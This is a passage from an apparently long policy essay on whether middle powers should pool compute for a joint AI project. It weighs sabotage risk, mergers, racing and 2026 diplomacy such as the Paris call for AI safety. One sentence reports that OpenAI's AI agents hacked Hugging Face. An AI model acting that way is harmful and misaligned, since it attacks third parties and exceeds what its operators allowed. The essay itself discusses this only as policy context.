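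A project that looked likely to succeed might also provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive advantage. They discuss methods from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. Their argument is about great powers, which can deter each other. A group of middle powers has less to threaten in return, and may have weaker defences.

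Dividing a training run among several countries would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but not harder to tamper with. Openness might reduce the motive for sabotage, though. Brundage prefers a public effort on security because other states could mistake a secret one for an attempt to race ahead.

### One project or several

Brundage proposes to address racing by merging the competitors. He argues that the best safety researchers and security engineers now each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable AI. A merged project far ahead of everyone else could also take its time, because small outside projects would be too far behind to win even if they ignored safety.

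This argument requires a large lead, and a coalition of followers would shrink the current one. Anyone who finds Brundage convincing should therefore want the leader inside the project, as he does. He wants the United States to lead it from the start, with early roles for its close intelligence partners and for the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. He says China's role can't be postponed for long.

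He suggests starting small, with one company committing 1% of its compute, another matching it, the first going to 3%, and so on. Each commitment would take effect only if enough others joined. If OpenAI has about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 1% would be 50,000, or roughly twice the capacity of JUPITER. Followers could match that, and the seven gigafactories at full size would match 12%. Pooled compute might therefore be more useful for gaining a say in such an agreement than for competing with the leader, since states that contribute nothing can't expect much influence.

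*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, tentatively concludes that merging Western developers would be a mistake, though it finds the overall effect very unclear. A single project would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China. It might be easier to guard, but foreign governments would try harder to break in. The deciding concern was concentration of power, because an organization with the only frontier AI in the West would have no competitor able to expose or resist its abuses.

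Brundage accepts that a badly designed merger could concentrate power more than the present system does. He compares his plan for spreading control over the AI to the regulation of electricity utilities, which must serve everyone. The comparison is limited because a utility can't use its power stations to outwit its regulator, and the state behind the regulator is far stronger than the company.

A separate coalition is less vulnerable to this problem because its independence doesn't rest on voting rules that the leader's government might ignore. But a follower can't both remain an outside check and share the safety benefits of a merger. If I had to choose, I would take a moderately capable outside check, and prefer the merger only if AI progress became so fast that separate developers couldn't keep their systems under control.

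### Is second place worth having?

Leicht's objection that a second-best model offers little protection is strongest if better AI speeds up AI research, because a small gap then grows into a large one. A coalition could spend its hundreds of billions and remain nearly as exposed as before.

A defender weaker than the leader may still be strong enough, depending on who attacks. A hospital's most likely attackers are criminals using stolen or downloadable models, and a defender with plenty of chips and a model a few months old could hold them off. It would be much less likely to hold off the leader's government using unreleased systems. Brundage suspects that an AI able to design new biological weapons is dangerous however much AI the defenders have, and he expects physical defences to matter more against such weapons.

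A coalition can lag further behind the leader in bargaining than in war, because its model only has to be good enough that members can refuse a bad offer. But if the leader's advantage compounds, a substitute worth 70 this year might be worth 40 in two years, and the leader's threat would regain most of its force.

The race model and Leicht's objection both assume that the winner takes nearly everything. If so, a coalition close behind the leader adds danger and gets little protection in return. If AI instead remains a market with several good suppliers, second place is worth having, and the leader has less reason to cut corners to stay first. A near-frontier project would therefore be most dangerous when coming second helps least, which favours modest plans over near-parity unless governments are confident that they could match the leader.

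### What middle powers have signed in 2026

So far, middle powers have put more effort into agreeing on rules than into joint training runs. In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) called coordination on AI "close to impossible". The United States and China were putting national advantage first, and middle powers were struggling with a widening gap in capacity. Chatham House advised states to prepare for a crisis that might change this.

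In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and several proposals followed in September. In her annual State of the Union address on the 16th, Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries.

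Five days later, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

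The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch and that the statement is not binding and doesn't define the thresholds.

Canada's proposal is more specific. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters on 22 September that he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would evaluate models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. The board had not yet launched when Solomon spoke.

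### The Paris call

Emmanuel Macron brought governments and developers together on 9 November. The leaders or ministers of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out what the signatories of the resulting Paris call for AI safety and security promised:

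- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and create ways to shut those systems down.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and set up secure channels for whistleblowers.

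Six states and ten companies signed, according to BetaKit. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, two of the largest owners of AI chips. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contains no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, which may make a common standard harder to reach.

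Judging by the race model, the public repository could raise the risk. In the table, the risk is always higher when teams know everyone's capability than when they know nobody's, and when μ is 4 it is also higher than when teams know only their own. But the published evaluations would also show how safe each model is, and Armstrong and colleagues leave out the penalties that customers or regulators might then impose on a careless developer.

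### Would shared compute help the diplomacy?

Evaluators need far less compute than developers. They can often test a closed model through the developer's service, and need their own chips mainly for open models and for experiments that developers don't want to host. The leaders who signed the September statement want countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Time on existing public supercomputers could provide part of this access without a joint laboratory.

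A joint frontier project would fit less well with these efforts. Von der Leyen could hardly ask American companies to slow down while the EU funded a project meant to overtake them, because they would suspect her of trying to give it time to catch up. Pacing agreements also get harder with more frontier developers, because each one has to trust all the others. And the project would compete with public evaluators for the same small group of specialists.

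The laboratory that seven European states launched in December avoids most of this conflict, because its founders don't plan to match the leaders. Finland and the Netherlands belong to it and have also signed both declarations. If a larger project followed, its members could reduce the conflict by accepting the Paris commitments for their own models first and by promising not to train anything beyond what the leaders had already released. That promise would keep them behind the leaders, so a government that wanted parity would refuse it.

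More compute probably wouldn't bring the missing signatories in. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a commentary by a former OECD official, describes how quickly governments created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and how the 2021 agreement on a global minimum corporate tax unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States. Limiting access to customers is a more direct way to apply pressure. European authorities could refuse to buy models that independent evaluators haven't tested, which requires legislation and staff rather than a training cluster.

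Middle powers may still need some shared institution of their own. Brookings observes that they tend to align with Washington's Pax Silica when they haven't built a framework to complement it. A more modest option is for pairs of countries to cooperate on using AI. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada combine expertise, resources and standards so that both can put AI to use faster.

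The diplomacy will also advance before the gigafactories are running. Britain plans to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, but the first gigafactories are unlikely to open before the end of 2028.
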